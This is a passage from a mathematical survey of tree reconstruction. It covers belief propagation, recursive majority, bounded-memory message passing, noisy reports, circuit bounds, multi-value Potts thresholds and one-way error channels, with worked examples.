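where m on the right is the child's value and κ is a positive constant that depends on λ. Without the denominator, this is the contraction by dλ² again. The denominator is the slack that decides the critical case, and it has the same form as a rule for electrical circuits. A network with conductance C, connected in series with a resistance R, has conductance C/(1 + RC). Following the recursion up the tree shows that m at the root is at most a constant times the conductance between the root and the leaves, when each edge at level k has resistance 1/λ²ᵏ. If the conductance falls to zero with depth, so does the observer's information.

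If a tree branches evenly and has about nᵃ/λ²ⁿ nodes at level n, its total resistance behaves like the sum of 1/nᵃ over all levels, which is finite only if a > 1. The root's bit can therefore be recovered when the number of nodes exceeds critical growth by a factor of n², as in the earlier example with n² · 2ⁿ nodes, but not when the factor is only n.

Lyons had found the same resistance condition for a different question, whether an infinite path from the root survives when each edge is kept with probability λ². So on any infinite tree with the same flip probability on every edge, reconstruction is possible exactly when such a path can survive. *An Information-Percolation Bound for Spin Synchronization on General Graphs* (2018) uses this link to prove that reconstruction is impossible whenever λ² is at or below the critical value for survival. At the critical value, the argument needs the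 paths to die out. They do on regular trees, but they can survive on the tree with n² · 2ⁿ nodes at depth n, so the stated result is too strong there.

Pemantle and Peres also considered an observer who receives independent coin tosses and mistakes them for the leaves of a broadcast. Below the threshold, the probability the observer assigns to each value of the root tends to one half, as it does with real leaves. Above the threshold it does not tend to one half, so an observer who applies Bayes' rule correctly can keep favoring one value of a bit that had no influence on the data.

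### How small the advantage is just above it

For every d, as on the binary tree, the information that survives at a flip probability slightly below the critical value is proportional to the distance τ from that value. For d = 3, Gu and colleagues bound it between 7.5τ and 13.9τ bits. This does not directly determine the advantage over guessing, because the same amount of information can take different forms that give different advantages.

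On the binary tree with τ = 0.01, about 0.08 bits survive if the constant Gu and colleagues conjectured is right. How often the observer guesses the root's bit correctly depends on how that information is spread across leaf patterns. If the observer learns the bit for certain in 8% of cases and nothing in the rest, the guess is right 54% of the time, and the advantage over chance is proportional to τ. If every leaf pattern favours one value equally weakly, the guess is right 67% of the time, and the advantage is proportional to √τ. Gu and colleagues could not prove which rate is correct, but their numerical bounds gave an exponent of 0.504, and they conjectured √τ.

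A result that Jain and colleagues published a year earlier implies that the conjecture is right. They proved that as the noise rises to the critical level, the distribution of 2p − 1, rescaled to unit variance, approaches a bell curve. The advantage Δ is the average absolute value of 2p − 1, which for a bell curve centred on zero is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. The bounds that Gu and colleagues compare show that the variance is proportional to τ, so Δ is proportional to √τ. With the constant they conjecture, Δ is about 2.7√τ on the binary tree, and the best guess is right about 63% of the time at τ = 0.01 and 54% at τ = 0.001.

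The bell curve appears because each subtree gives only weak evidence near the threshold. The value of 2p − 1 at a node is then close to λ times the sum of its children's values, so over many levels it becomes a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions. To pass this sum up the tree without loss, a node needs messages with many possible values. Jain and colleagues use this to prove that aggregators with limited memory stop working before the threshold.

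## Passing summaries upward: what limited and noisy reports cost

Suppose now that no node sees all the leaves. Each node directly above the leaves reads its d leaves and sends a summary to its parent. The parent combines its d summaries into one, and so on up to the root. Jain and colleagues call any such scheme a message-passing algorithm. It consists of a set of allowed messages and a rule for each node that turns its children's messages into its own.

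Global majority can work this way, since each node can add up its children's totals, but the totals grow with the tree. With three children per node and depth 10, the root's total can take 59,050 values, which requires about 16 bits, and each further level adds about 1.6 bits. How much accuracy is lost when messages are kept short, or when some are lost on the way, depends on what the best rule would send.

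### Belief propagation

The best rule is belief propagation. A node's message y is the probability that its bit is +1 minus the probability that its bit is −1, given all the leaves below it. It lies between −1 and +1, and a leaf's message is simply its value. If the children send y₁, …, y_d, the parent computes two products,

A = (1 + λy₁)(1 + λy₂) … (1 + λy_d)

B = (1 − λy₁)(1 − λy₂) … (1 − λy_d)

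and sends

y = (A − B) / (A + B).

The factor 1 + λyᵢ is proportional to the probability of the leaf values below child i if the parent is +1, and 1 − λyᵢ to their probability if the parent is −1. The edge between parent and child weakens the child's message from yᵢ to λyᵢ. The factors multiply because the subtrees are independent once the parent's bit is fixed.

If d = 3 and ε = 0.1, then λ = 0.8. For a node whose three leaves are +, − and −, A = 1.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.072 and B = 0.2 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 0.648. This gives y = −0.8, or a 90% probability that the node is −1. If all three leaves are +, the same formula gives y = 0.997.

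These are the groups in the nine-leaf pattern from the section on counting, where five leaves are + but the root is more likely −1. The root receives the messages 0.997, −0.8 and −0.8. The first multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by 1.798/0.202, or about 8.9. Each of the others multiplies the odds in favour of −1 by 1.64/0.36, or about 4.6, for a combined factor of about 20.8. The odds are therefore 2.3 to 1 for −1, which is the 70% stated earlier. The unanimous group is outweighed because its evidence has to cross one noisy edge, which limits a child to shifting the odds by at most a factor of 1.8/0.2 = 9, however many leaves below it agree.

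The formula is Bayes' rule applied at one node, so a node's message is exact if the messages below it are. The leaves' messages are exact, so all the others are too. The sign of the root's y is therefore the more likely value of the root given all the leaves, and no other method can guess right more often. The computation takes one pass up the tree.

The method's weakness is that its messages get longer at each level up the tree. With three children per node, a parent of leaves can send 4 different values of y. Nodes at the next three levels can send up to 20, 1,540 and about 610 million. A real computer rounds the values of y, so it matters how much rounding the method can tolerate.

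When the incoming messages are all close to zero, the formula reduces to λ times the sum of the children's messages, as in the previous section. Belief propagation is then almost the same as adding up the leaves, which is why a plain count has the same threshold.

### One-bit verdicts: recursive majority

The shortest possible message is one bit. Under recursive majority, each node reports the majority of its children's verdicts as its own. For now, let d be odd, so that there are no ties. The rule is easy to implement and doesn't require knowing ε, which Jain and colleagues give as reasons for its popularity in biology.

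Let u be the probability that a node's verdict matches its own bit, minus the probability that it doesn't. A leaf has u = 1. Its parent's bit differs from the child's with probability ε, so the child's verdict agrees with the parent's bit with a bias of only λu. The parent then takes a majority of d independent votes, each with bias x = λu. Write f(x) for the bias of that majority. Each level of the tree therefore replaces

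u by f(λu).

For three children, a vote with bias x is right with probability q = (1 + x)/2, and the majority is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. In terms of biases this is

f(x) = (3x − x³)/2.

For small x the curve is close to a straight line with slope 3/2, and for larger x it lies below that line. If λ times the slope is at most 1, u shrinks at every level and goes to zero. If it exceeds 1, a small u grows and settles at a positive value. For d = 3 the condition is 1.5λ > 1, or ε < 1/6, and the limiting bias is √((3λ − 2)/λ³). At ε = 0.1 this is 0.884, so the root's verdict is wrong 5.8% of the time even on a very deep tree. Belief propagation does at least as well, so its error there is between 2.8%, a lower bound for any rule, and 5.8%.

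For any odd d, a vote changes the result only when the other d − 1 votes are tied, so the slope of f at zero is d times the probability that d − 1 fair coin tosses split evenly. Setting λ times this slope equal to 1 gives the limit that Mossel states in closed form.

| Children per node (d) | Slope of f at zero | Recursive majority works below ε = | Kesten–Stigum value of ε | dλ² that recursive majority needs |
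|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.167 | 0.211 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.233 | 0.276 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 0.297 | 0.333 | 1.49 |

The slope grows like √(2d/π), but it would have to grow like √d to reach the threshold. *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) gives this shortfall as a factor of √(2/π), or about 0.8, for large d. Compensating for it requires π/2 times as many children, about 57% more.

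Between the two values of ε, recursive majority fails slowly. For d = 3 and ε = 0.2, the bias shrinks by a little over 10% per level. Recursive majority recovers the root bit correctly 62% of the time at depth 10, 54% at depth 20 and 50.2% at depth 50. A single majority vote over all the leaves is right at least 55.6% of the time at any depth.

Each node can also take a majority of the bits stored ℓ generations below it, a rule Mossel describes, so that rounding to one bit happens once every ℓ levels instead of at every level. For three children, the same slope calculation shows that the limit rises from 0.167 to 0.181 with ℓ = 2 and to 0.190 with ℓ = 3. Mossel proved in 1998 that this is the best use of ℓ generations if each node stores one bit, and that the limit stays strictly below 0.211 for every ℓ.

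One clear advantage of recursive majority over counting is that it contains local damage. In the tree with d = 3, ε = 0.1 and depth 10, the leaf total averages 6,340 when the root is +1. Anyone who controls the 6,561 leaves below a single node at level 2 can set them all to −1 and pull the average total below zero. Recursive majority would count that node as one wrong vote out of three, and the other two could overrule it.

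*How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* shows that recursive majority can still recover the root when an adversary controls entire subtrees. Suppose the adversary takes over the subtree below every edge that flips. A node's verdict is then reliable only if most of its children are both uncorrupted and right. With three children per node, recursive majority works up to ε = 1/9, where the verdict is still right 84% of the time. Above 1/9, the adversary can make the verdict on a deep tree wrong almost every time. Without an adversary, the accuracy falls continuously to one half as ε rises to 1/6.

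### Ties and parsimony on the binary tree

With two children per node and ties broken by a coin toss, a one-bit majority has the same distribution as the report of a child picked at random, so the second child adds no accuracy. The bias u therefore becomes λu at every level and decays to zero for any ε above zero.

Biologists avoid this with parsimony, a method that assigns values to the internal nodes so that as few edges as possible join different values. The first pass works up from the leaves, and each node takes its children's value if they agree. If one child has + and the other has −, the node records a question mark. If one child has a question mark, the node takes the other child's value. A second pass from the root downward fills in the remaining question marks.

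The question mark makes the difference. Let c be the proportion of nodes with a question mark at some level, and count a question mark as neither right nor wrong in u. Working through the cases gives a new bias of

λ(1 + c)u.

A larger c helps because a node that receives one verdict and one question mark passes the verdict up. When u is small, c settles at 1/3, because a level with one third question marks produces the same fraction at the next level. The signal survives if 4λ/3 > 1, which means ε < 1/8. At ε = 0.1, the root's accuracy approaches about 77% as the tree gets deeper, if a coin toss replaces a question mark at the root.

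A count works on the binary tree up to ε = 0.146, so parsimony fails between 0.125 and 0.146 although the leaves still hold information. (Mossel's survey prints the inequality the wrong way round, with parsimony working for ε at or above 1/8, but its next sentence makes the intended meaning clear.)

### The bounded-memory theorem

These rules suggest that short messages always hurt recovery. Evans and colleagues conjectured that no message-passing algorithm with a fixed number of possible messages can work all the way to the threshold. Mossel credits Yuval Peres, one of those colleagues, with a similar conjecture that also covers algorithms in which each node can look ℓ generations down. The 1998 result on one-bit rules covered the case where every node uses the same rule and that rule treats + and − symmetrically.

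Jain and colleagues proved the conjecture for regular trees in 2019. Let L be the number of possible messages, so that each message holds log₂ L bits, and let ε(L) be the highest flip probability at which some rule with L messages still beats guessing on arbitrarily deep trees. Write ε_c for the Kesten–Stigum value. For each d there are positive constants c and C such that, for every L of at least 2,

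L^(−C) ≤ ε_c − ε(L) ≤ L^(−c).

The first inequality means that the tolerable noise with L messages is strictly below the threshold, and the second means that the gap shrinks as a power of 1/L. The rules may be randomized and may differ between levels, but all nodes at one level must use the same rule.

The theorem also covers nodes that scan a fixed number of generations down, because each child can forward its own value and what its descendants stored in a message that is still bounded.

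Compressing d messages into one can destroy an arbitrarily small share of the evidence, so we cannot prove the first inequality by showing that every compression loses at least some fixed share. Suppose each of two children reports 1 with probability 0.001 if the parent's bit is −1 and 0.002 if it is +1, and the parent reports 1 if either child does. The two children almost never report 1 together, so the parent's single bit keeps 99.9% of the evidence, measured by the divergence J from the previous section. If the two probabilities were 0.45 and 0.55, the same rule would keep only 67%.

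For one-bit messages, Jain and colleagues show that a rule can keep nearly all the evidence only in lopsided cases like the first one. Repeating the rule makes the rare report more common, so the advantage doesn't last. Rules that alternate between "either" and "both" from level to level need a more careful argument. With three possible messages, the probabilities can spiral toward the extremes without settling, so the general proof uses a different idea.

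The proof tracks s, the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, given only the message. Just below the critical noise level, dλ² is barely above 1, so evidence grows very little from one level to the next. A scheme that still works there and is nearly optimal for L messages must therefore lose almost no evidence when it compresses. Its values of s then add up from level to level, as 2p − 1 did in the previous section, so their distribution approaches a bell curve.

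But with only L possible messages, s can take at most L values. Such a distribution is always at least 1/(2L) away from any bell curve, where distance is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, relative to the spread. Close enough to the threshold, the scheme would need the distribution of s to be closer to a bell curve than that, which is impossible. Most of the technical work goes into ruling out schemes that put their evidence into rare, nearly certain messages, because the sum would then approach a bell curve too slowly.

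For the second inequality, Jain and colleagues run belief propagation but round each message to one of L intervals of equal width. They also add noise to the leaves to make the messages' average strength easier to control. On the binary tree, at a small distance τ below the critical flip probability, their argument needs about 1/(4τ) distinct messages. Their lemma requires roughly the square of this number, but its proof does not need the extra messages. 27 messages (under five bits) are enough at τ = 0.01, and 252 (under eight bits) at τ = 0.001.

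The lower bound on L is much weaker. L must grow at least like τ to the power −1/13, so the required number of messages might increase only tenfold when τ falls by a factor of 10¹³. The number needed near the threshold lies between the two bounds. For a designer, the second inequality matters more than the first. Going from one bit to a few bits recovers most of the lost range, and only an observer who wants to work arbitrarily close to the threshold needs exact probabilities.

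Rounded belief propagation requires the value of ε. Jain and colleagues note that a version of recursive majority that spans several levels does not, and that it also works at any fixed distance below the threshold, but needs more bits to get equally close.

The theorem also depends on messages going only upward. Glauber dynamics, a method from physics, stores only one bit per node, but it repeatedly redraws a randomly chosen node's bit according to its neighbours' current bits, including the parent's. Mossel notes that it recovers the root whenever dλ² > 1.

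### When the reports are noisy too

All the messages so far arrive intact. Suppose now that each one-bit verdict flips on the way up with probability (1 − γ)/2, where γ is the reporting reliability. The verdict of a child then agrees with the parent's bit with bias γλu, and recursive majority replaces

u by f(γλu).

The signal survives only if λγ times the slope of f at zero exceeds 1. For three children, this means λγ > 2/3. If ε = 0.1 on the way down, the signal survives only if reports flip at most 8.3% of the time. Only the product λγ matters, so a flipped copy sent down and a flipped report sent up have the same effect on the parent's estimate.

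If both error rates are 10%, then λγ = 0.64, and each level multiplies a small bias by 0.96. The root's verdict is right 86% of the time at depth 2 and 69% at depth 10, and it approaches 50% as the depth grows. If both error rates are 5%, the verdict is right 95% of the time at any depth.

The general argument in the paper by Jain and colleagues covers every way of combining the reports. The proof of the converse in the previous section showed that the divergence J grows by at most a factor dλ² per level. A noisy report shrinks it further, by some factor η below 1 that depends on the type of noise. So J changes by at most

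dλ²η

per level, and if this is below 1, no message-passing algorithm works on deep trees, whatever its memory. For a bit that flips with reliability γ, η is γ², and success requires dλ²γ² of at least 1.

The table compares this limit with recursive majority when the error rate is the same in both directions.

| Children per node (d) | λγ that recursive majority needs | λγ below which every one-bit scheme fails | Highest equal error rate, recursive majority | Error rate above which every one-bit scheme fails |
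|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.533 | 0.447 | 13.5% | 16.6% |
| 9 | 0.406 | 0.333 | 18.1% | 21.1% |

The bound also applies to richer messages. If each report has a probability δ of being replaced by something unrelated, η is at most 1 − δ. With three children and δ = 0.1, the highest tolerable flip probability falls from 0.211 to at most 0.196. Jain and colleagues also consider belief propagation messages with Gaussian noise added, cut off at −1 and +1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, η is at most 0.954, and the highest tolerable flip probability for three children falls to at most 0.204. The actual losses may be larger.

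Noise in the reports is easier to repair than noise in the copies if a node can send its verdict more than once with independent errors. With a 10% error rate, a majority of three transmissions is wrong only 2.8% of the time, which raises γ from 0.8 to 0.944. In the example with 10% errors both ways, λγ then rises from 0.64 to 0.755, and the root's verdict is right 89% of the time at any depth, although repeating the reports does not correct errors made on the way down.

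### Why logic circuits can do better

*Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2019) shows a result that appears to contradict the bounded-memory theorem. At every noise level, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can carry out belief propagation with a depth proportional to the depth of the tree. Each gate has at most two inputs, and each wire carries a single bit. The circuit outputs the more likely root value except when the two values are almost exactly equally likely.

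The circuit differs from a message-passing algorithm in how often it can use a leaf. In message passing, each leaf sends its value upward once, and all information about a subtree reaches the rest of the tree through one bounded message. The circuit can read the same leaf many times, and many wires can leave the same subtree. According to Jain and colleagues, the number of repetitions grows exponentially with the depth.

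Moitra and colleagues use these repetitions to avoid storing probabilities. For each node they build a randomized circuit that either outputs a bit or fails. When it outputs a bit, the bit is +1 with exactly the probability belief propagation assigns. The parent's circuit samples the children's bits in this way, checks whether they are consistent with one value of the parent, and tries again if they aren't. The frequency of +1 among many one-bit samples then represents a probability that would take many digits to write down.

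On large trees, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth stays fixed as the tree grows does no better than guessing the root bit, at any noise level, if its size is polynomial in the number of leaves. This holds even if each gate can take unlimited inputs. For suitable values of λ, however, the same kind of circuit can generate a sample of the broadcast from random bits, so producing the leaves is easier than recovering the root bit from them.

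If the circuit can also use gates that compare a weighted sum with a cutoff, it can match belief propagation's accuracy in the limit, provided dλ² is above some constant. The circuit takes the majority of the leaves below each node at a level near the top, then looks up the optimal guess for the resulting pattern in a table. With three children per node and depth 20, it would take a majority below each of the 27 nodes at level 3 and use a table with 2²⁷, or about 134 million, entries. Using majorities doesn't reduce accuracy in the limit because, well above the threshold, belief propagation does as well with noisy readings of a level as with exact ones. Moitra and colleagues conjecture that the method works for every dλ² above 1.

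These guarantees are for typical leaf patterns. For some values of λ and d, finding the more likely root for every possible leaf pattern, including those the broadcast almost never produces, is as hard as any problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve.

When messages have more than two values, recovering the root from typical leaves can be that hard too. Moitra and colleagues construct a broadcast with 16 values in which an observer can recover the root at least 99.9% of the time, even though λ is zero and counting is therefore useless. Beating a random guess in this broadcast is again as hard as any problem that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve. They conjecture that the same hardness holds everywhere below the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

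Later work measures difficulty by the degree of a polynomial in the leaf values, which is the largest number of leaves multiplied together in one term. *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials* (2021) discusses how this ranks methods differently from message length. Counting all the leaves has degree 1 but needs longer messages as the tree gets deeper. Recursive majority uses one-bit messages, but with three children per node it has degree 3ⁿ, because the majority at each level includes the product of its three inputs.

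*Optimal Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (2025) proves that, for any broadcast process below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, a polynomial that estimates the root must have degree at least some positive power of the number of leaves. An earlier lower bound by Huang and Mossel was only logarithmic in the number of leaves. The newer bound adds nothing for a symmetric bit, because below the threshold the leaves of a deep tree hold no information about the root. It matters for messages with more than two possible values, where the leaves can still determine the root when a count of their values reveals nothing about it.

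## Messages with many values, and errors that run one way

With a symmetric bit, counting the leaves stops working at the same noise level as the best possible rule. This is not always true when the message has many possible values, or when errors are much more common in one direction than the other. The threshold dλ² = 1 still applies to counting, but an observer who uses the positions of the leaves can sometimes recover the root when dλ² < 1.

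### What takes the place of λ

For a general message, an error matrix M describes each edge. Its (i, j) entry is the probability that a child has value j if its parent has value i. Suppose that a 0 turns into a 1 with probability 0.1, and a 1 turns into a 0 with probability 0.3. If every 0 has a score of −1 and every 1 has a score of 3, the child of a 0 scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the child of a 1 scores 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 3 = 1.8. Both averages are 0.6 times the parent's score, so the average score of a leaf at depth n is 0.6ⁿ times the root's score.

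A set of scores with this property is an eigenvector of M, and the factor 0.6 is its eigenvalue. Every error matrix also has the eigenvalue 1, which belongs to scores that are the same for all values and so carry no information. The second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value takes the place of λ, because its scores fade most slowly. For two values it equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, or 1 − 2ε when both are ε. It is negative if children tend to differ from their parents. With three or more values it can be complex, in which case λ² stands for the square of its absolute value.

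Mossel and Peres (2003), in *Information Flow on Trees*, used these scores to extend the earlier proof for the leaf sum. The same steps show that the total score of the leaves gives information about the root at any depth if dλ² > 1. The proof also extends to irregular trees, as it did for the leaf sum.

### Counted leaves, noisy leaves and exact leaves

An observer who knows only how many leaves have each value cannot do better than this. Mossel and Peres proved that if dλ² < 1 and every value can eventually turn into every other, these counts become independent of the root as the depth grows. They expect the same at dλ² = 1 and proved it for bits with unequal error rates and for messages whose values are all equally likely to be confused with one another.

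The threshold is also dλ² = 1 for an observer who knows the positions of the leaves but sees each one through strong extra noise. Janson and Mossel (2004), in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees Is Determined by the Second Eigenvalue*, considered three kinds of noise. A leaf's value may pass through several more noisy edges, be replaced with some probability by a random value, or be missing. If dλ² > 1, the leaves keep some information about the root under any noise short of total. If dλ² < 1, some fixed level of noise destroys all of it. For missing leaves, the proof also needs every value to be able to turn into every other in a single step. The case dλ² = 1 remained open.

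Their proof tracks a measure, related to the chi-squared distance, of how much the leaf distributions for different root values differ. Crossing an edge multiplies the measure by at most about λ². Combining d subtrees multiplies it by only slightly more than d if it is already small. Strong noise on the leaves makes it small at the start, so when dλ² < 1 it shrinks at every level. With exact leaves it starts large, and combining subtrees can then multiply it by much more than d. For the symmetric bit, each level multiplies the divergence J from the proof of impossibility by at most dλ², however large J is, so exact leaves don't widen the range in which recovery is possible.

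### Why agreement between siblings is evidence

In the simplest case with many values, the message takes one of q equally likely values. Each child copies its parent with probability λ and otherwise draws one of the q values at random, possibly the parent's own. The second eigenvalue of the resulting error matrix is λ. If dλ ≤ 1, the unbroken lines of copies from the root die out, so reconstruction is impossible for any q.

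In *Reconstruction on Trees* (2001), Mossel proved that dλ > 1 is enough for reconstruction when q is sufficiently large, even if dλ² < 1. This is because two siblings rarely agree by accident when there are many values to draw from. If two siblings have the same value at λ = 0.5, the probability that their parent had a different one is 10% for q = 2, 1% for q = 100 and 0.1% for q = 1,000.

In the simplest rule based on this idea, the observer works up from the leaves and marks a node with a value whenever at least two of its children have that value or are marked with it. With 25 children per node and λ = 0.16, dλ = 4 and dλ² = 0.64. Let p be the chance that a node is marked with its own value. This happens if at least two children copied the node and are themselves marked correctly, and each child meets both conditions with probability λp. Going up the tree, p settles at about 0.89.

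False marks do not build up either. A false mark with a given value needs two children that carry that value. If e is the chance of such a mark one level down, each child carries the value with probability at most 1/q + e. There are 300 pairs of children, so the chance at the next level is at most 300 · (1/q + e)². With q = 100,000, this bound stays near 3 in 100 million at every level, or 0.3% summed over all the wrong values. The observer therefore recovers the root almost 89% of the time at any depth, whereas a symmetric bit with the same d and λ would be lost.

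This simple rule works only when dλ is above a constant, about 3.35 for large d. To cover every dλ > 1, Mossel's proof uses a subtree of agreeing nodes that branches only once every several levels. A node has on average (dλ)^ℓ exact copies among its descendants ℓ levels down, which exceeds any constant when ℓ is large enough.

### Two, three, four and five values

The number of values that counts as large depends on d. For a given q, Mossel and Peres proved that reconstruction is impossible if

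q · dλ² / (2 + (q − 2)λ) ≤ 1.

The proof lets an observer who is trying to tell two root values i and j apart also learn the value of every node in the tree that has neither value. This leaves a symmetric bit on a smaller random tree, made up of the nodes reached through i's and j's only, so the threshold for a bit on an irregular tree applies. For q = 2 the condition is dλ² ≤ 1, and as q grows it approaches dλ ≤ 1.

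Between these extremes, Sly (2008), in *Reconstruction of Symmetric Potts Models*, found that the behaviour changes around q = 4. Suppose that the observer draws a guess at random from the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the q values, and let x be the probability that this guess is right, minus 1/q. When x is small, one level up the tree changes it to approximately

dλ² · x + ½ · d(d − 1) · λ⁴ · q(q − 4)/(q − 1) · x².

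The second term has the same sign as q − 4. For q = 2 and q = 3 it is negative, so a small x shrinks to zero whenever dλ² ≤ 1. For q ≥ 5 it is positive and can make up for a first term slightly below x. With q = 5, many children per node and dλ² = 0.999, the two effects balance at x ≈ 0.0016, so x shrinks to zero if it starts below that value and grows if it starts slightly above it.

When the leaves are exact, x starts at 0.8, far above the balance point, and Sly proved that the information then never dies out if q ≥ 5 and dλ² is close enough to 1. Strong noise on the leaves can make x start below the balance point, which is why the threshold for noisy leaves remains at dλ² = 1.

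For q = 3, a negative second term is not enough to prove impossibility, because x first has to become small. Sly could prove this only for large d, where the sum of the many weak contributions from the children is nearly normal. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (Mossel, Sly and Sohn, 2022) extended the result to q = 4, where the second term is zero, and to trees in which each node has a random number of children.

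The table shows what is known for λ > 0. The last column applies the Mossel–Peres bound to a tree with three children per node, where dλ² = 1 at λ ≈ 0.577. According to Sly, later work improved these bounds.

| Possible values (q) | Is dλ² = 1 the exact threshold? | With d = 3, reconstruction is impossible at least up to λ = |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes, for every d | 0.577 |
| 3 | Yes for large d, open for small d | 0.530 |
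| 4 | Yes for large d, open for small d | 0.500 |
| 5 | No, for any d | 0.479 |
| 100 | No, for any d | 0.346 |
| Growing without limit | No, the threshold tends to dλ = 1 | 0.333 |

For messages with q ≥ 5 possible values, nobody has a formula for the exact threshold. Sly showed that for fixed q and large d, the critical λ is C/√d, where the constant C depends on q and is less than 1. On a tree, belief propagation can recover information between this value and the Kesten–Stigum threshold with little computation, though researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do so in the related problem of finding communities in networks.

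If λ is negative, a child is less likely than chance to have its parent's value. For negative λ and four values, Mossel and colleagues proved that reconstruction is possible for some dλ² below 1 on regular trees with up to 24 children per node. They also proved that the threshold is exactly dλ² = 1 when each node has enough children, but they did not specify how many are enough or settle the cases between 25 and that number.

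In the extreme case, a child never has its parent's value and takes each of the others with equal probability. The observer can then work by elimination, since a node whose children show all the other q − 1 values must have the missing one. The eigenvalue is −1/(q − 1), so counting needs more than (q − 1)² children per node, or 9,801 for q = 100. Elimination needs only about q · (ln q + ln ln q + 1), according to results that Sly cites, or roughly 710. The best proof of impossibility that he cites reaches about 640. (Both figures leave out corrections that become negligible only for large q.)

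### Unreliable leaves when there are many values

Janson and Mossel's theorem covers a fixed number of values. In *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet*, Lee (2026) studied noisy leaves when q grows with the depth of the tree, and found that if dλ > 1, the best possible accuracy with noisy leaves approaches the same limit as with exact leaves.

The proof starts from an idealized message in which every fresh draw gives a value that has never occurred before. Two leaves can then have the same value only if it was copied along every edge of the path between them, so every node on that path has it too. If two leaves with the same value lie below different children of a node, the node's value is known with certainty.

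With d = 3 children per node and λ = 0.5, an unbroken line of copies from the root reaches the leaves of a very deep tree with probability 0.76. The probability that such lines pass through at least two of the root's children is 0.33. The best accuracy in the idealized model is therefore between 33% and 76% at any depth. For a symmetric bit with the same d and λ, all information about the root disappears as the tree gets deeper.

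The leaves can even become arbitrarily unreliable as q grows. In Lee's example, each leaf has its correct value with probability q^(−θ) and otherwise a random wrong one. The accuracy limit is unchanged if θ is less than ln(dλ)/ln d, which is 0.37 for d = 3 and λ = 0.5. With θ = 0.3 and a million values, only 1.6% of the leaves are correct. The tree must also be deep enough to produce many correct copies of the root's value, which takes well over 10 levels in this example.

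The result also requires that the number of children not vary too much from node to node and that errors be spread over many wrong values. A single wrong value that appeared on a large share of the leaves would produce false agreements throughout the tree.

Lee's result is consistent with Janson and Mossel's theorem that, for each fixed q, some level of leaf noise destroys all information when dλ² < 1 < dλ. It implies that this level approaches total noise as q grows. Lee credits Yu and Polyanskiy with proving that, for the symmetric bit above its threshold, noisy leaves allow the same accuracy as exact ones in the limit of infinite depth, provided each leaf retains some information.

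### Errors that favour one direction

When a bit's two error rates are unequal but close, the Kesten–Stigum threshold is still exact. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved this in *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels*. For each d, they showed that reconstruction is impossible for all dλ² ≤ 1 if the error rates differ by less than some margin, which they did not compute. Some researchers had come to believe that the threshold was exact only for perfectly symmetric errors, and the theorem disproved this. When the rates are very unequal, Mossel's 2001 results show that reconstruction is sometimes possible with dλ² < 1.

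A bound by Mossel and Peres often settles individual cases. Let s be the probability that a given child of a 0 has value 1, plus the probability that a given child of a 1 does. Reconstruction is impossible if dλ² is at most the smaller of s and 2 − s. In the example with error rates 0.1 and 0.3, λ² = 0.36 and s = 0.8, so reconstruction is impossible with two children per node, since 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 is less than 0.8. It is possible with three, since 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 is above the Kesten–Stigum threshold of 1.

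In the extreme case, an edge turns a 1 into a 0 with probability ε but never turns a 0 into a 1. If the root is 0, every leaf is 0, so a single 1 among the leaves proves that the root was 1. The observer fails only if the root was 1 and every copy of that 1 was lost before reaching the leaves.

The 1s below a root of 1 form a branching process, in which each has d(1 − ε) children with value 1 on average. They survive or die out like the unbroken lines in the symmetric case, so with λ = 1 − ε, reconstruction is possible exactly when dλ > 1. The probability x that the 1s eventually die out is the smallest solution of

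x = (ε + (1 − ε)x)ᵈ,

because each of the root's d children must either be 0 or have descendants that die out.

When agents pass an instruction down a hierarchy, a 1 could mean that the instruction is present and a 0 that it is absent. An agent that forgets the instruction makes a one-way error. An agent that turns "do this" into "don't do this" as often as the reverse makes a symmetric error. The table compares how much of each error a very deep tree can tolerate.

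| Children per node (d) | Highest reversal rate per edge, (1 − 1/√d)/2 | Highest omission rate per edge, 1 − 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.146 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 0.333 | 0.889 |

Suppose that d = 3 and the error rate is 25%. If the errors are reversals, the leaves of a very deep tree carry no information about the root. If they are omissions, x is 0.018, so the observer misses fewer than 2% of the instructions that were present and never reports one that was absent. At an omission rate of 50%, dλ² is only 0.75 and x is 0.24, but an observer who starts with equal odds on the two root values is still right 88% of the time. If any leaf is 1, the observer can be certain that the instruction was present. If all leaves are 0, the probability that it was absent is 81%.

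A single leaf with a 1 proves that the root is 1 only if no edge can turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose each node has three children, the omission rate is 50%, the depth is 20, and each edge turns a 0 into a 1 with probability one in a million. If the root is 0, about 7,000 of the 3.5 billion leaves will have the value 1 on average. A root of 1 would add about 3,300 to that average.

The theorem about counting also applies again at this tiny error rate, because each value can now turn into the other. Since dλ² < 1, the number of 1s becomes useless on a deep enough tree. (With strictly one-way errors, counting leaves does work below dλ² = 1, because a single 1 proves that the root was 1.) Reconstruction using the positions of the leaves remains possible whenever dλ > 1 and the rate of invented 1s is small enough, according to Mossel and Peres's summary of the 2001 results.

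Mistakes in reading the leaves can also remove the advantage. Let χ be the chi-squared divergence between the leaf patterns for a root of 1 and those for a root of 0, which is the average squared relative difference between a pattern's two probabilities when the root is 0. With one-way errors, an edge multiplies χ by exactly λ². Combining d independent subtrees turns it into (1 + χ)ᵈ − 1. Each level therefore replaces

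χ by (1 + λ²χ)ᵈ − 1,

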